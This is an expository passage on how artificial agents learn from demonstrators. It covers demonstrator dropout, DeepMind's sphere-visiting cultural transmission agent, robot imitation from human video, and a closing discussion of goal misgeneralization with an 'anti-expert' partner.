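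However, the experts averaged only 15.84. An observer that fully caught up with them would have gained 0.4 achievements, which is well within the variation between runs, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit of that size. The experiment gives better evidence of why the agents didn't watch. They seldom stayed within sight of each other, and when Ye and colleagues rewarded them for staying close, they did so but completed fewer achievements. Following someone takes time away from exploring and gathering materials. In a separate experiment, agents that were all learning from scratch did benefit from one another's crafting tables, which they could use without having watched them being built. More than 90% of the time that an agent used a table, another agent had built it.

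### Dependence on a present demonstrator

Borsa and colleagues' observer learned to find the demonstrator, get as close to it as possible and follow it to the goal. It did more than copy the demonstrator's moves. When the researchers gave an observer four diagonal moves that the demonstrator lacked, it used them more than half the time. Without further training, the observer could also follow the demonstrator to new goals in a world of nine rooms.

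When Borsa and colleagues removed the demonstrator, the observer went to a goal if one was in view, and otherwise waited in its starting room for the demonstrator to appear. It had been through the rooms many times but had not learned their layout because it had never needed to.

They fixed this with a form of demonstrator dropout, which means removing the demonstrator during training or testing. They first hid the demonstrator with a probability of 0.25, then raised this to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, and later to 0.75 and finally 1. By the end, the observer could find the goal by itself. But the last stage was entirely solo practice, so we can't tell how much of this skill came from watching.

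Ndousse and colleagues followed the same problem through one training run. The observer first learned to solve the three-tile task through its own exploration, and could do so alone. After about 500,000 episodes with demonstrators always present, it had come to rely on them. Its score with demonstrators kept rising while its score alone fell, and it no longer explored at all without them. From that point, Ndousse and colleagues also trained a copy of the agent with demonstrators in only 25% of episodes. The copy stayed good at the task when alone and could still use demonstrators when they were present. It also did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone, but this is a weak comparison because those agents had never got past their first point. These results come from a single run, and Ndousse and colleagues did not compare different proportions of solo training.

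Agents can come to depend on others even when they could have managed alone. In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2026) trained agents to reach a hidden patch that was always in the same place. Earlier work had shown that the four distinguishable walls gave agents enough information to find it. Up to five other agents were also present, some walking straight to the patch and some wandering at random. The evolutionary training method tried many variants of a network and favoured the better ones, judged only by how quickly they reached the patch.

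Govoni and Romanczuk then tested each agent alone and with another agent parked on the patch. Typical dependence on others rose sharply when at least two of the agents in training had known the way. About a third of the agents still navigated by themselves. Others had become followers that hardly moved when alone. The rest were hybrids that used the walls for most of the journey but needed to see another agent to finish it. A hybrid would be easy to mistake for an independent navigator because it sets off in the right direction even when alone.

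How well an observer copes with losing its demonstrator also depends on what else it learned while following. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of follower in a grid with several rewards of different sizes. The researchers programmed both kinds to follow an expert, making each move a compromise between the learner's own preference and a step towards the expert. One kind learned only how valuable each move was, while the other also learned a map of where each move led. After ten episodes the expert disappeared. The followers without a map then did worse than similar learners that had been alone from the start, probably because they had little reliable experience away from the expert's usual routes. Those with a map kept improving and eventually overtook even the learners that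 had done best while the expert was there.

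## What does the agent remember once the demonstrator has gone?

Borsa and colleagues' observer learned to manage without its demonstrator, but slowly, and the skill was stored in the network's weights. People can learn faster. Someone who follows a colleague to a meeting room in the morning can usually find it again that afternoon. To do the same, an artificial agent has to hold the demonstration in its network's temporary state.

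Researchers at DeepMind trained an agent that can do better after watching a demonstrator and go on doing better once the demonstrator has left. They call this "cultural transmission". They first described the agent in a 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The journal version is *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

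### The coloured spheres

The agent moves around a simulated square of bumpy ground, about 20 to 30 metres across, with obstacles that it has to jump over or walk around. It must visit several coloured spheres in a particular repeating order. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The demonstrator is a scripted bot that repeatedly visits the spheres in the correct order. Both the order and the positions of the spheres change at random from one episode to the next, so the agent can't store the answer in its weights.

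It is hard to guess the order. A cycle has no starting point, so we can begin with any of the n spheres, and the other n − 1 can then follow in (n − 1)! ways, which means (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1. Two of these cycles earn points, the chosen one and its reverse. The chance of picking a correct cycle at random is therefore

2/(n − 1)!

An agent that guesses the order has a 1 in 3 chance of being right with four spheres, 1 in 12 with five and 1 in 60 with six. It could also work out the order by trial and error within an episode, but it would lose points and have to remember which attempts had failed.

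The agent senses its surroundings with 196 simulated laser beams. Each beam detects what kind of object it hits, how far away the object is and, for a sphere, its colour. The demonstrator is another kind of object to be detected, and the agent never receives the demonstrator's commands or its knowledge of the order.

### A score for transmission

To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues tested an agent under three conditions, in tasks that it had not met in training. The demonstrator was present for the whole episode, for the first half only, or not at all. If the agent's scores are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the demonstrator's own score is E, the transmission score is

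CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

The first term is the agent's gain from having the demonstrator there throughout, and the second is its gain when the demonstrator leaves halfway through. The table shows the transmission score for four imaginary agents, assuming the demonstrator scores 20.

| Agent | Demonstrator throughout | First half only | Never | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
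| Remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Only follows | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Remembers partly | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Needs no demonstrator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

For the agent that only follows, the two terms are ½ × 20/20 = 0.5 and ½ × 10/20 = 0.25. For the agent that partly remembers, they are ½ × 16/20 = 0.4 and ½ × 14/20 = 0.35. Both add up to 0.75, although the first agent is helpless once it is alone and the second is not. The second agent scores 18 when the demonstrator stays for the full episode, so it should score about 9 in half of one. It scores 16 when the demonstrator leaves halfway, so about 7 of those points must have come from memory. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the metric does not separate these cases well. The simplest remedy is to look at the agent's score after the demonstrator leaves.

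The last row shows another limitation. The metric measures how much an agent benefits from the demonstrator, so an agent that is excellent on its own scores zero. In general, an agent that never outdoes its demonstrator cannot score more than 1 − A_solo/E. In the Minecraft-like game described earlier, the experts were barely better than agents that couldn't see them, so even perfect transmission would have scored only about 0.025. Ye and colleagues found transmission scores of −0.056 without the extra prediction task and −0.010 with it. They also compared agents trained separately under the three conditions, whereas Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the same agent under all three. Ye and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can remember a demonstration within an episode.

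### What the agent needed in order to remember

Bhoopchand and colleagues identified five ingredients in the training and removed them in turn, averaging over ten training runs for each version.

The agent's memory was a recurrent network with 512 units. With a network of the same size that kept nothing from one moment to the next, the agent scored zero. This is worse than one might expect, since an agent could in principle follow a visible demonstrator without remembering anything. Agents that trained without a demonstrator also scored zero and learned to avoid the spheres altogether, much as Ndousse and colleagues' ordinary learners had stopped after their first tile.

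The third ingredient was an "attention loss". During training, the network also had to predict the demonstrator's current position relative to the agent, using the memory state and the agent's current action. Without this task, the agent treated the demonstrator as background noise and scored zero again. The designers didn't reward the agent for watching, but the task trained its memory to keep track of the demonstrator. They also tried past and future positions, but the current position worked best, so the task they used did not directly train the agent to recall the demonstrator's past movements.

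That training came from demonstrator dropout within each episode. At every step there was a small chance that the demonstrator would vanish or, if it was already hidden, reappear. For the best agent, this chance varied between 2 in 1,800 and 40 in 1,800. An episode lasted 1,800 steps, so the demonstrator came or went between 2 and 40 times on average. The agent could not tell when it would next be alone, so it did better if it stored the solution while the demonstrator was still visible.

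Borsa and colleagues and Ndousse and colleagues had removed the demonstrator for entire episodes. That teaches an agent to manage alone, but gives it no demonstration to remember in those episodes. When Bhoopchand and colleagues kept the demonstrator present throughout training, the agent learned faster at first because it could always follow, but it could not carry on once the demonstrator had gone.

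The last ingredient was tasks that grew more varied as the agent improved. Training started in small, nearly empty worlds and gradually widened the ranges of seven settings, including world size, the number of obstacles, the demonstrator's speed and the dropout rate. A range widened when the agent's transmission score at the edge of that range rose above 0.85 and narrowed when the score fell below 0.75. An agent that only follows the demonstrator scores about 0.75, so the tasks presumably became harder mainly when the agent was remembering something. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start barely learned, and those trained on a random mix of easy and hard settings reached only about half the best agent's transmission score.

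Bhoopchand and colleagues call this a "minimal sufficient" set of ingredients, which seems fair for this task and learning method. They don't claim that this holds everywhere, and they suggest that the attention loss might be unnecessary in a simpler world or with a more powerful learning algorithm.

### From following to experimenting

In a small, empty world with four spheres, the researchers left out the adaptive tasks and watched how the agent changed during training. It went through four phases:

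1. It learned to move and explore, with little improvement in its score.
2. It learned to follow the demonstrator, and its transmission score rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the order and continue alone, and its transmission score approached 1.
4. It learned to find the order by itself, and its transmission score fell back towards 0 while its points kept rising.

In the fourth phase, the agent tried out the spheres, worked out the correct cycle from the results and then repeated it. It did better than the demonstrator, a bot that always went through the centre of each sphere, because it had found that touching the edge was enough.

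Agents trained alone never learned to experiment like this. Following the demonstrator seems to have given the agent points to learn from before it could solve the task itself. Dependence on a demonstrator grew with practice in Ndousse and colleagues' training run, but here more practice on the same small task made the agent independent, probably because dropout kept forcing it to act alone.

The researchers were more interested in memory than in experimentation, so they prevented the fourth phase for their main agent. They did this by making the tasks harder as the agent improved, so that it could always benefit from the demonstrator. Training this agent took more than 300 hours, at roughly four million steps an hour.

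### How long the memory lasts

The main recall test used four spheres and lasted 9,000 steps, five times as long as a training episode. The demonstrator was present for only the first 900 steps. The agent kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods after that, while an agent trained without dropout could not do so for even the first.

The agent could also learn from a human. A member of the research team recorded demonstrations, moving less regularly than the bot and never taking quite the same path twice. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the agent's transmission score with these recordings reached 0.85 on four spheres in an empty world, although the best agents had trained only with more than four. All the recordings came from one person, so they don't show how well the agent would learn from other people.

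When the route had six spheres and crossed itself many times, the agent could follow the demonstrator perfectly but did not reliably remember the route afterwards. The same happened on large, bumpy ground with dense obstacles, beyond anything in training. A full round takes longer in a larger world, so the agent has to remember the beginning for longer before it has seen the whole cycle. The preprint suggests that more training, a larger memory and training on longer stretches of experience might all help.

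Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, used a more gradual form of dropout. Each episode consisted of several attempts at the same task. In attempt k, counting from 0, the learner could see the demonstrator at any given step with probability

p = 1 − k/(K − 1)

where K is the number of attempts. With five attempts, for example, the probabilities are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the learner always finishes alone. The tasks included remembering a sequence of digits and visiting goals in a hidden order on a 7-by-7 grid. These agents learned from others without an attention loss, which supports the suggestion that simpler worlds may not require one.

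Cook and colleagues wanted learners that could finish alone because they planned to use them as demonstrators. An agent that could only follow would have had nothing to show once its own demonstrator had gone. After training, they froze the weights and let the best agent of each generation demonstrate for the next, so later generations could gain from earlier ones only through behaviour and temporary memory. Later generations did better than a single agent with the same total amount of experience.

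### A route or an order?

An agent that does well after the demonstrator leaves might simply have become better at exploring while the demonstrator was there. Bhoopchand and colleagues checked this with a version of the two-option test used on budgerigars. The agent could earn the same reward by going round each cycle in either direction, so the demonstrator went one way in one episode and the opposite way in another. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went in the demonstrated direction in every correct cycle it completed. This is strong evidence that the direction came from the demonstrator, but it doesn't show how often the agent succeeded, because it covers only correct, completed cycles.

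The agent may be remembering its own trip rather than the demonstration, because it usually follows the demonstrator round before it disappears. The network also receives the agent's latest reward as an input, so each correct sphere confirms that the route is right, and every solo round refreshes the memory. Rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also repeats a wrong route after a misleading demonstrator leaves. An experiment could separate watching from doing by keeping the agent still until the demonstration ends.

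Bhoopchand and colleagues also leave open whether the agent stored a route, meaning a set of places to go, or the order of the spheres, such as red, blue, yellow, green. Both memories produce the same behaviour because the spheres never move within an episode. To distinguish them, the researchers propose moving the spheres when the demonstrator disappears, while leaving the order unchanged. An agent that had stored the order would look for the red sphere in its new position, while one that had stored a route would go to where the sphere used to be.

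The demonstrator's route was right only because it passed through the spheres in the correct order. An agent that stored the route but not the reason it was right would still score perfectly on every recall test described so far.

The researchers also examined the memory itself by training a simple classifier to judge from its 512 units whether the demonstrator was present. A few "social neurons" carried most of the information about this. The agent trained without the attention loss had no such neurons. The researchers also found a unit that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it had just earned a point there. Neither finding explains how the agent stores which sphere comes next.

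### Copying choices and boosting values

An observer's stored knowledge is easier to examine if it is in tables. Keßler and colleagues used such observers in the grid experiment, where some followers that copied the demonstrator's choices did badly after it disappeared. Other observers in the experiment used the demonstrator differently, and comparing them with the copiers shows how much the outcome depends on what an observer does with the same demonstration.

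The grid was 10 by 10 squares, with walls and four possible reward sites worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points. An episode ended when the observer reached a site worth more than 0 points or had made 40 moves. The demonstrator, which had practised for 120 episodes, was present for the observer's first ten episodes and absent for the next ten.

An observer that copied choices mixed two policies:

π = (1 − ω) × π_own + ω × π_follow

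Here π_own is the observer's own preference, π_follow is the policy of always stepping towards the demonstrator, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the observer follows. The observer learned only from the squares it visited itself and the rewards it received.

The other kind of observer boosted the value of the actions it saw. It kept a table of expected rewards, Q(s, a), like the one described earlier. When the demonstrator took an action, the observer raised its own entry for that square and action by a fixed bonus κ:

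Q(s_dem, a_dem) ← Q(s_dem, a_dem) + κ

If the demonstrator turns left at a junction on the far side of the grid, the observer then rates turning left there more highly, even if it has never visited the junction. Keßler and colleagues compare this to local enhancement. The observer does not try to infer why the demonstrator turned left.

Each kind of observer had two versions, one with a map of where each move led and one without. After a real move, an observer with a map replayed moves it had made before, used the map to work out their results, and updated its values. Information about a reward could then spread to distant squares without the observer walking there again.

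Observers that boosted values performed as well as the demonstrator both while it was present and after it left, with or without a map. The scores of observers that copied choices without a map collapsed once it left. Boosting raises values at every square on the demonstrator's path, and the observer keeps those values after the demonstrator leaves. An observer that copies choices keeps only what it learns from its own journey, though with a map it can use that narrow experience to plan better.

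### Acquiring a map without inferring one

Keßler and colleagues also compared the observers' tables with the demonstrator's. Some similarity was inevitable because all the agents had explored the same grid, so the relevant comparison is with observers that had learned alone. Every kind of social observer except the choice-copier without a map had values closer to the demonstrator's than the lone learners did. The observers with maps, whether they had copied choices or boosted values, also had maps closer to the demonstrator's. The resemblance was strongest near the rewards.

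The demonstrator's behaviour led the observer to useful parts of the grid, where the observer built its own, similar map through ordinary learning, without receiving the demonstrator's. Copying behaviour can therefore give an observer some of a demonstrator's knowledge, even if the observer never works out what the demonstrator knows or wants. But this works only if the observer can already learn how the world is laid out and visits enough of it to do so.

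The researchers then changed the task after the demonstrator left. In one experiment, they swapped the values of two reward sites. Scores fell at first for nearly all the observers. Boosted values had a drawback, because they still favoured actions that had led to the old reward. The observer had stored that an action was good, but not which reward it led to. All the observers with maps recovered, because they could use the new rewards to revise their plans, but the scores of choice-copiers without maps collapsed again.

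In another experiment, the observers started one square further from the centre. Most social observers' performance dipped briefly and then recovered, and those with maps stayed ahead of lone learners with maps. The choice-copiers without maps again did badly.

Two features of the design may have exaggerated that collapse. Keßler and colleagues tuned the social observers' settings, including how strongly they followed, for the ten episodes with the demonstrator, but tuned the lone learners' settings for all twenty. The choice-copiers were therefore optimised for a period in which depending on the demonstrator had no downside, much like the sphere agent trained without dropout. The observers without a map also measured their distance from the demonstrator as if there were no walls, so they may have followed it less efficiently from the start.

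The value-boosting observers had an easier job than a robot with a camera would have, because they knew exactly which action the demonstrator had taken in which square and had the same four moves available. Keßler and colleagues did not include an observer that tries to infer the demonstrator's goals or beliefs, so their simulations can't show what such inference would add. They also did not move the walls after the demonstrator left, which would have tested whether an observer with a map notices when the map is out of date.

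## How does an agent turn what it saw into actions of its own?

A robot that watches a person through a camera has a harder job than the observers in Keßler and colleagues' grid, because it has a different body and isn't told which actions the person took. For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might watch a woman take an egg out of a carton. She curls three fingers under the egg and steadies it with her thumb. The gripper can only open and close, so it can't reproduce her hand's movements.

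To turn what it saw into actions of its own, an agent must solve the correspondence problem. *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer* (2019) defines this roughly as finding actions that take the robot from a posture corresponding to the demonstrator's, through corresponding subgoals, to corresponding poses. The hard part is deciding what "corresponding" means. If a woman takes an egg out of a carton, the robot could match the path of her wrist, the points where she touched the egg, or only the egg ending up outside the carton. Matching the wrist's path would be imitation, and matching only the result would be emulation. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) recounts that Chrystopher Nehaniv called a 2007 paper on the subject "Nine Billion Correspondence Problems", referring to how many adjustments a learner may have to make.

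A designer can specify in advance how the movements an agent observes should correspond to its own. In *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms*, Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues (2020) defined a distance between the poses of two different arms and trained one simulated arm to keep that distance small. *DIRIGENt* (2025) mentions another option, altering the video so that the person looks like a robot. Most research takes one of four other approaches.

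### Recording the commands

The simplest solution is for a person to give the demonstration with the robot's own body, either by pushing its arm through the motion or by steering it remotely (teleoperation). The robot records what its cameras saw and which commands its motors received, and behaviour cloning trains it to produce those commands from those images. The robot doesn't have to translate human movements into its own, because the recorded commands are already ones its motors can carry out.

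Teleoperation takes a robot, a skilled operator and a great deal of time. One well-known model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of it, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot models that turn images and instructions into movements.

Software agents can get such records more easily. Costa and Botelho (2014), in *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*, designed agents that publish each action they take, along with the conditions they perceived when they took it, for other agents to read. This is useful because some actions, such as sending a message, leave no visible trace in the environment, so an observer that relies on visible changes alone will miss them.

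Even a complete record of commands leaves out the operator's goal and, unless the robot has sensors for it, how hard the fingers pressed. Failed attempts are also a problem, because plain cloning would copy them as faithfully as successful ones. According to Kadam and Parsa, some newer models can use failed attempts because the policy also receives information during training about how good each episode or action was.

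Cloning can also preserve a habit after the reason for it has gone. People who steer a many-jointed robot hand tend to move slowly, partly to stay accurate and partly to protect the hardware. As Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, point out, the cloned policy is then slow as well, although nobody is steering it any more. They also trained a policy on versions of the demonstrations that skipped frames, so that each step covered more of the movement. On a table-tidying task, this policy cut the average time from 82 seconds to 40 and still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. When they simply skipped commands from a policy trained at normal speed, it took about as long but succeeded in only 10. (Failures of cloned policies that have nothing to do with speed come later.)

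### Working out the missing commands

Most videos come without commands. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, proposed that the robot fill them in from its own experience:

1. Before it sees any demonstration, the robot tries random actions and records its own state before and after each one.
2. It uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates P(a | s, s′), the probability that action a came between state s and state s′.
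3. For each pair of successive frames in the demonstration, it takes the most probable action as the label.
4. It trains a policy on the labelled frames by behaviour cloning.

Suppose the demonstrator is another robot with the same gripper, and the video has three frames. In the first, the open gripper is above an egg. In the second, it is around the egg, still open. In the third, it has closed. The observer has practised with the commands "up", "down", "close gently" and "close hard".

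During practice, its gripper went from the first position to the second 40 times, 38 of them after "down" and 2 after other commands, when the arm sagged, so the probability of "down" is 0.95. The gripper went from open to closed 50 times, 27 of them after "close hard" and 23 after "close gently", so the probability of "close hard" is 0.54. The observer therefore labels the first frame "down" and the second "close hard". The third frame gets no label because no frame follows it. Cloning then trains the policy to give each command in response to its frame.

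The first label is almost certainly right, but the second is little better than chance. If the demonstrator closed its gripper gently, the observer will break the egg. More practice won't help as long as the closed gripper looks the same whether it grips gently or hard. Torabi and colleagues' inverse model also uses only the robot's own part of the scene, which allows the robot to reuse the model for other tasks. A crack spreading across the egg would therefore not affect the model's labels.

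Random practice may also seldom produce the movements the task requires. Torabi and colleagues address this by having the robot try out its cloned policy, add the results to its records and retrain both networks, although this means more trial and error after the demonstration.

A human hand poses a bigger problem, because it never appears in the robot's practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Videos*, Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to describe images without revealing whether they showed a person or a robot, while keeping the information the inverse model needed. The inverse model could then label human videos with robot actions. The method assumes that every human state and action has an exact robot counterpart, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. With the videos, their simulated robots learned tasks from less than half as many samples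 as reinforcement learning from scratch needed.

Schmeckpeper and colleagues also had to invent rewards, so they gave a large one to the last frame of every video. If a video had ended with a broken egg on the floor, this method would have treated the broken egg as the goal. Their robots could correct such errors because they also learned from rewards of their own, but a robot that only cloned the labelled video could not.

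Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse dynamics models as less dominant than they once were, but *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) still uses them.

### A code for actions without names

The third route reverses the order. The system first learns from video alone that certain kinds of change keep recurring, and only later finds out which robot commands produce them. In a typical design, one network f receives two successive frames and compresses the difference into a short code z, called a latent action. A second network g receives only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame:

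z = f(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)  and  ŝₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, z)

The code is too short to hold the whole second frame, so the prediction is best when the code holds what changed between the frames. With eight possible codes, code 3 might come to mean a hand moving down and code 7 a hand closing, although nobody has labelled either. A policy π(z | s) then learns to predict the next code from the current frame. Finally, a little experience on the robot is enough to link code 7 to the command that closes the gripper.

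*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) used this order because learning an inverse model through trial and error can take a lot of data. Most of the learning happens offline, and the robot needs only a limited number of its own trials. Kadam and Parsa list three recent robot models, LAPA, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA, that learn latent actions from human or web video and use a small extra network to turn those actions into real commands.

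Like the second route, this one loses information about force, because gentle and hard grips that look alike will get the same code. The code may also include unrelated changes between frames, such as a jolt of the camera or a person walking past. VLA-JEPA reduces this problem by predicting a summary of the next frames instead of their pixels, so its training does not reward it for reproducing irrelevant detail. Failed attempts are useful for learning the code, since a fumbled grasp shows how hands move as well as a good one does, but a policy trained to predict the codes in those videos would learn to fumble.

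### Learning what is possible

An observer can also use a demonstration without copying it. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Bob Price and Craig Boutilier designed an observer that needs to know neither the demonstrator's commands nor its goals. It records only which situation followed which, and uses this to improve its own model of the world. They called this implicit imitation. (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the term more broadly, for any learning from demonstrations without recorded actions.)

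The observer estimates V(s), the total reward it can expect from situation s onwards, with this equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σ P_own(s′ | s, a) V(s′), Σ P_dem(s′ | s) V(s′) }

R(s) is the observer's own reward in situation s, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the sums run over the possible next situations s′. The first term in the braces is the best the observer can expect from any action a, based on its own experience. The second is what it can expect from doing whatever the demonstrator does in that situation, based on how often each next situation followed.

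In the latched-door example, the demonstrator goes through the door to charge, but the observer has a full battery and wants a parcel from the same room. The observer has never opened the door, so its own term is 0, but it has seen the demonstrator get through on 9 of 10 attempts. If being in the room is worth 10 points to the observer and γ is 0.9, the first update raises the value of standing at the door from 0 to 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1. The observer now has a reason to go to the door and experiment with the latch, even though it doesn't yet know which command lifts it. The method can work when the goals differ because the update uses the room's value to the observer. If the observer wanted nothing there, that value would be 0 and the demonstrations would not change its plans.

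One lucky passage through the door could mislead the observer, so it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from both estimates and uses the demonstrator's only if that is still higher. To act on the demonstrator's estimate, the observer picks whichever of its own actions seems to have results most like the demonstrator's, and sometimes explores at random in case it has picked the wrong one.

The method also requires the observer to see the demonstrator's situation in full, know its own rewards in advance and be able to do what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator has legs and steps over a ledge, a robot on wheels may wrongly conclude that it can cross there too. Price and Boutilier therefore added a test of whether the observer can reproduce a step, and a search for a short detour if it can't.

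Implicit imitation discards the demonstrator's commands and goal by design, but it can use failed attempts, because they also show where actions lead. Like the observers with maps in Keßler and colleagues' grid, an observer that learns this way could revise its plans if the parcel moved to another room. The method's weakness is that the observer cannot learn from what the demonstrator avoids. If the demonstrator never opens a door because there is a fire behind it, the observer has no data about that door. To learn from the avoidance, it would have to infer the demonstrator's reasons, which is a separate problem.

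### Robots trained on human video

The robots that have benefited most from human video in 2025 and 2026 mostly use a variant of the first route. Software tracks the person's hands in three dimensions and uses geometry to convert their movements into robot movements. The system then clones these movements as if an operator had recorded them.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this at the company Physical Intelligence. They started with a model trained on many kinds of robot data, then trained it further on an equal mix of robot demonstrations and human video. Each video showed something missing from the robot demonstrations.

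| Task | What only the human video showed | Human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home used in the test | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

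The scores for the first two tasks are success rates, while those for the others measure how many objects or eggs the robot placed correctly. In the egg task, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it did not sort them by colour. It learned the sorting rule from people and used its existing skill to carry it out.

The human video helped only when the model had trained on varied robot data. With none of that data, or with a quarter of its variety, the model gained nothing from the video. Kareer and colleagues also found the model's internal representations of human and robot data were separate at first and overlapped more as the robot data became more varied. This suggests that the model had learned part of the correspondence between the two for itself, although it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the improvement.

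The videos were easier to learn from than ordinary footage. The people in them repeated set tasks, kept their hands in view and wore cameras on their heads and sometimes their wrists. The researchers also added written descriptions of each step. They did not estimate how far a gripper should open, because this is hard to judge from a hand holding an object. The robot therefore learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

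The amount of video used for training has grown quickly. In May 2025, *EgoDex* (2025) described its 829 hours of video as the largest dataset of its kind. By February 2026, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA had trained a model on more than 20,000 hours (*EgoScale*, 2026). They converted 21 tracked points on each human hand into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The robot then learned five difficult tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe, using 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task. Its average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

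The error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily too, and Zheng and colleagues fitted it with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, so D presumably counts thousands of hours. Each doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002. The formula fits the data very closely, but it is based on only five amounts of video.

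Zheng and colleagues also tested how little robot data a new task needs. They first trained the model on 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from matching scenes. It then learned to fold a shirt from 100 human demonstrations and a single robot demonstration, and succeeded 88% of the time. It unscrewed bottle caps 55% of the time, with the same amount of data for each of three bottles. Models that had missed either earlier training stage failed.

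Human video helps a robot much more when it comes with hand movements that the robot can use. Ma and colleagues, at the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, tested this with 7,831 hours of human video and four real tasks, such as dealing cards and picking up eggs. The robot succeeded in 40 of 80 trials without any human video, 42 with video alone, 45 with arm movements added, and 52 with finger joints added as well. The gain from video alone is too small to mean much, and even the total gain of 12 trials is uncertain. But a score that credited partial success also rose, from 69% to 88%, and most of that rise came with the arm and finger movements.

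In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. The models became better at predicting where the robot's wrist should go, but not consistently better at predicting how it should turn or what the fingers should do. After further training on robot data, success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another.

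The difference may lie partly in how the researchers described the fingers. Yuan and colleagues used the positions and angles of the fingertips, whereas Ma and colleagues used joint angles. Zheng and colleagues compared the two and found fingertip data less reliable, because small errors in it can turn into impossible joint angles. When they left the fingers out of the description, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

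These robots are still unreliable on unfamiliar and delicate work. On the 50 core tasks of HandsOn, a collection of 66 simulated tasks for robot hands, Ma and colleagues' model had the highest average success rate of those compared, at 30.6%. Tracked hand movements don't record how hard a person presses, so the robot can learn this only from its own demonstrations, if at all.

Preparing the videos removes still more. Yuan and colleagues cut theirs into clips with a recognisable goal and a visible completion, and both types of model made smaller errors with these clips than with uncut recordings. This is a sensible way to match each movement to its description, but it also tends to remove attempts that people abandoned or got wrong. A robot trained on such clips may therefore have seen very few examples of what a person does after dropping a cup.

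## What does an agent do when the demonstrator is wrong?

Robots that learn from edited video seldom see a person make a mistake. In training, DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent never saw its demonstrator visit the spheres in the wrong order.

### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the trained agent with new partners, including an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The partner stayed for the whole episode, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and, averaged over 100 random seeds, scored far below a policy that acted at random.

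The agent had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert, because its latest reward is one of the network's inputs. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow as far as the second sphere, lose a point there, and then start exploring.

The agent could have done even better by working out the correct order from its penalties. Since the correct cycle earns points in either direction, each of the five spheres has two right neighbours and two wrong ones. Suppose the anti-expert visits A, B, C and D, and the agent loses a point at B, C and D. The wrong neighbours of B are then A and C, so its right neighbours are D and E. The wrong neighbours of C are B and D, so its right neighbours are A and E. This gives the chain D–B–E–C–A, which closes into a cycle by joining A to D. An agent that reasoned this way would know the whole order after three penalties, so a demonstrator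 that is always wrong would be almost as useful to it as one that is always right.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows two episodes in which an agent copied a demonstrator's mistakes. In one, the demonstrator took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent switched too, although the old route had been earning it points. In the other, the demonstrator showed a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating it alone. Two episodes don't show how often this happens.

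The agent couldn't learn from a demonstrator that went to the wrong spheres, however skilfully, but it coped much better with one that moved clumsily towards the right ones. It could still remember the route when up to 30% of the demonstrator's movement was random noise, and could follow successfully at 50%, though it had never encountered a noisy demonstrator in training.

### Two rules that fitted the training

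The designers wanted the agent to learn "visit the spheres in the right order". It seems to have learned something closer to "follow the demonstrator and, once it has left, keep following its route". If the demonstrator is always right, both rules lead to the same sphere at every step and earn the same reward, so training on reward cannot favour the intended rule.

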